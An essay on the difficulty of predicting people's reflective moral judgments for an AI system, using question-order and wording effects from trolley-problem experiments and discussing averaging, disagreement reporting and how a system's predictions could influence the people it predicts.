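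Carlsmith accepts that different procedures may converge on the same results. Even if they don't, they may agree on a great deal. He doubts, for example, that many idealized versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks. He concludes that idealized selves can serve as advisers, but that a person has to decide for herself how far to follow them.

The experiments support only one part of his argument. They show that order can change conclusions within minutes, among people who know very little about the cases beyond what they have just read. No questionnaire can test whether order would still change the conclusions of someone who knew every relevant fact and had thought for years.

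### Small effects and close votes

Someone might object that leverage will usually be too low to worry about, because changing the wording shifts people's choices by only about 10 percentage points on average after correction for publication bias.

A leverage of 10 points would make no difference to most decisions with a clear majority, but it would matter when average support lies between 45% and 55%. If proposals were spread evenly between 0% and 100% support, it would decide about one in ten, and a leverage of 24 points would decide about one in four. The share would be higher for controversial proposals, which tend to divide people more evenly. Predicting people's reflective views would also be most useful for these proposals, because it doesn't take an elaborate system to find out what almost everyone agrees on.

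The correction also applies mainly to small published experiments on wording. The one-point shift on Switch comes from nearly 1,400 people, so publication bias in small samples can't explain it. But it covers only one kind of case, so it is weak evidence of how much order affects opinions on, say, taxation.

### Judgments that stay put

Some judgments barely move, which is another reason to expect low leverage. Question order shifted ratings of Push by only 0.3 points, and nobody has suggested that asking a different question first would make people approve of torturing children. A system would have almost no leverage over such judgments and could use them as fixed points when extrapolating the rest.

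This is a good argument against the idea that a clever enough presentation could make people conclude anything. But a few stable judgments don't settle the others. Even if Fred never accepts pushing, he can still conclude either that diverting the trolley is wrong or that the two cases differ. A stable judgment can even make another judgment unstable, as when condemning Push lowers people's opinion of Switch.

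Judgments about principles may be more stable than judgments about cases. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, case order hardly changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, so a system that chose the order could hardly influence that judgment. This could be a reason to design the system to start from principles, but that is also a choice of order, because a system that fixed Fred's principles first and made his verdicts conform would often reach different conclusions from one that fixed his verdicts first and made his principles conform.

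### Whether more reflection would help

Extrapolation is supposed to involve much more thought than anyone puts into a questionnaire. Yudkowsky imagines simulating a person who sits and thinks for a year, or who matures for another fifty years. Instructions that made people think for a minute and a half did not detectably shrink the order effect, but this is little evidence about whether a simulated year of thought would shrink it.

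Philosophers' careers are the closest thing to a test of longer reflection, and even familiarity with the trolley cases did not detectably protect philosophers from order effects. This is evidence against the idea that time alone will remove these effects, but probably few of them had spent much of that time checking their verdicts for order effects.

Longer reflection could also remove the order effect. In Gold and List's model, Fred never reconsiders a proposition he has accepted. Suppose instead that he considers all three together and gives up the one he is least sure of. If he is 95% confident that pushing is wrong, 70% that diverting is permissible and 60% that the cases are alike, he will always give up the claim that the cases are alike, regardless of the order in which he first met the propositions.

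This requires his confidence not to depend on the order in which he reads the cases. If reading Push first lowers his confidence in diverting from 70% to 50%, he will give up that judgment instead. To correct for this, he would have to recover the confidence he would have had without reading Push, but there may be no such neutral level, since he has to read the cases in some order. Long reflection might gradually remove the influence of the order, but it might also give him time to build arguments for the judgment it favored, and his confidence would then rest on those arguments.

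### Trying many presentations

The best reply is that a system can simulate Fred many times, with different wordings and orders, and report how much his conclusions vary. Experimenters can't do this with real people, who remember what they have already read.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disaster scenarios give some reason for optimism. In the first scenario they answered, philosophers and other academics together chose the risky programme about 82% of the time under "die" and 39% under "saved". They then answered a similar scenario with the opposite wording. The regression results imply that about 60% chose the risky programme in this second scenario under either wording, which is also about the average of the two first-scenario figures. In this case, showing people both wordings gives the same figure as averaging over separate wordings, and the system loses almost all its leverage.

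Averaging also appears to settle the question about Drop and Switch. Support is 46% in one order and 70% in the other, so the average is 58% and the proposition passes. But half the participants were told to reflect, and they rated cases alike less often. The figures below are estimates for the four combinations of order and instructions, calculated from the overall percentages and the regression. They assume that the instructions changed the odds by the same factor in both orders, which fits the lack of any detectable interaction.

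| Rated Drop and Switch alike | Switch first | Drop first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With instructions to reflect | 38% | 63% | 50% |
| Without instructions | 54% | 76% | 65% |

A system that averages over all four presentations predicts a comfortable majority, while one that counts only the reflective answers predicts a tie. There is a good argument for counting only the reflective answers, since the aim is to predict what people would think on reflection. But someone has to argue for that choice of presentations, and someone has to accept it.

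The full range of presentations is also too large to simulate. Ten cases can appear in 3,628,800 orders, even if their wording never changes. A random sample would represent the possible orders fairly well. Wordings are harder to sample because there is no complete list of them, and people may disagree about whether two descriptions pose the same question. DeKay's half-descriptions of each option, for instance, contained only true statements and produced a gap of 71 points. Most designers would exclude them as misleading, but they would need a rule to justify the exclusion.

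Reporting disagreement instead of averaging leaves more of the decision to people. The system could report that the proposition fails in one of the four presentations and passes in the other three, or apply Yudkowsky's rule and take no action. Someone must then decide how much variation is acceptable. The 24-point gap between the two orders would stop the system if the limit were 20 points, but not if it were 30. Taking no action also favours the existing arrangement, which may be bad for people with good reason to want change.

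Designers could ask the public which presentations should count. The wording of that question could also affect the answers, though the problem may be less serious there. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assume that philosophers would not accept order as a legitimate influence on their verdicts, and most other people would probably agree. If almost everyone prefers averaging over orders to letting the first case decide, however the question is worded, a system would have little influence over that choice. The experiments have not tested whether people have such a consistent preference.

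### Predicting people and influencing them

Whether a system predicts Fred's reflection or talks to him, the result depends on wording and order. But only talking to him can change what the real Fred thinks.

Designers can restart a simulation of Fred from the same point and try the other order. Once the real Fred has read Push before Switch, no one can find out how he would have judged Switch without it. If the system chooses badly in the simulation, designers can correct the prediction, but the real Fred may keep the opinion that a bad choice led him to and add his own reasons for it.

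The system's influence can also make its prediction look more accurate than it was. Suppose the system predicts that Fred will condemn diverting the trolley, then helps him think about it by showing him Push. This makes him more likely to condemn it, and if he does, his answer seems to confirm the prediction. A fair test would compare the prediction with the answers of people who thought about the question without the system's help, or who saw the cases in a random order.

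Even telling Fred the prediction may influence him. "On reflection, you would reject this" is a report about his own opinion, and experiments with false feedback suggest that such reports can change what people think for at least a week. Fred is also less likely to catch a mistake than the participants in those experiments, who might remember the answers they gave a few minutes earlier, because he hasn't yet reached the conclusion being predicted.

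Yudkowsky wanted the system to avoid this kind of influence. He thought a system that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would harm them, because they should work out their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves. But even a silent system would influence people, because its actions would change the world they live in and so what they later come to want. Yudkowsky recognised that the system would then be predicting wishes it had helped to shape, and said he was still working out how to keep this from becoming an endless loop.

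Withholding the prediction also has a drawback, because people who never see it can't object to how the system made it. If Fred learned that he would probably call Drop and Switch alike after reading Drop first, and different after reading Switch first, this might change his mind as well. But he would know that the order made the difference and could decide what to do about it.
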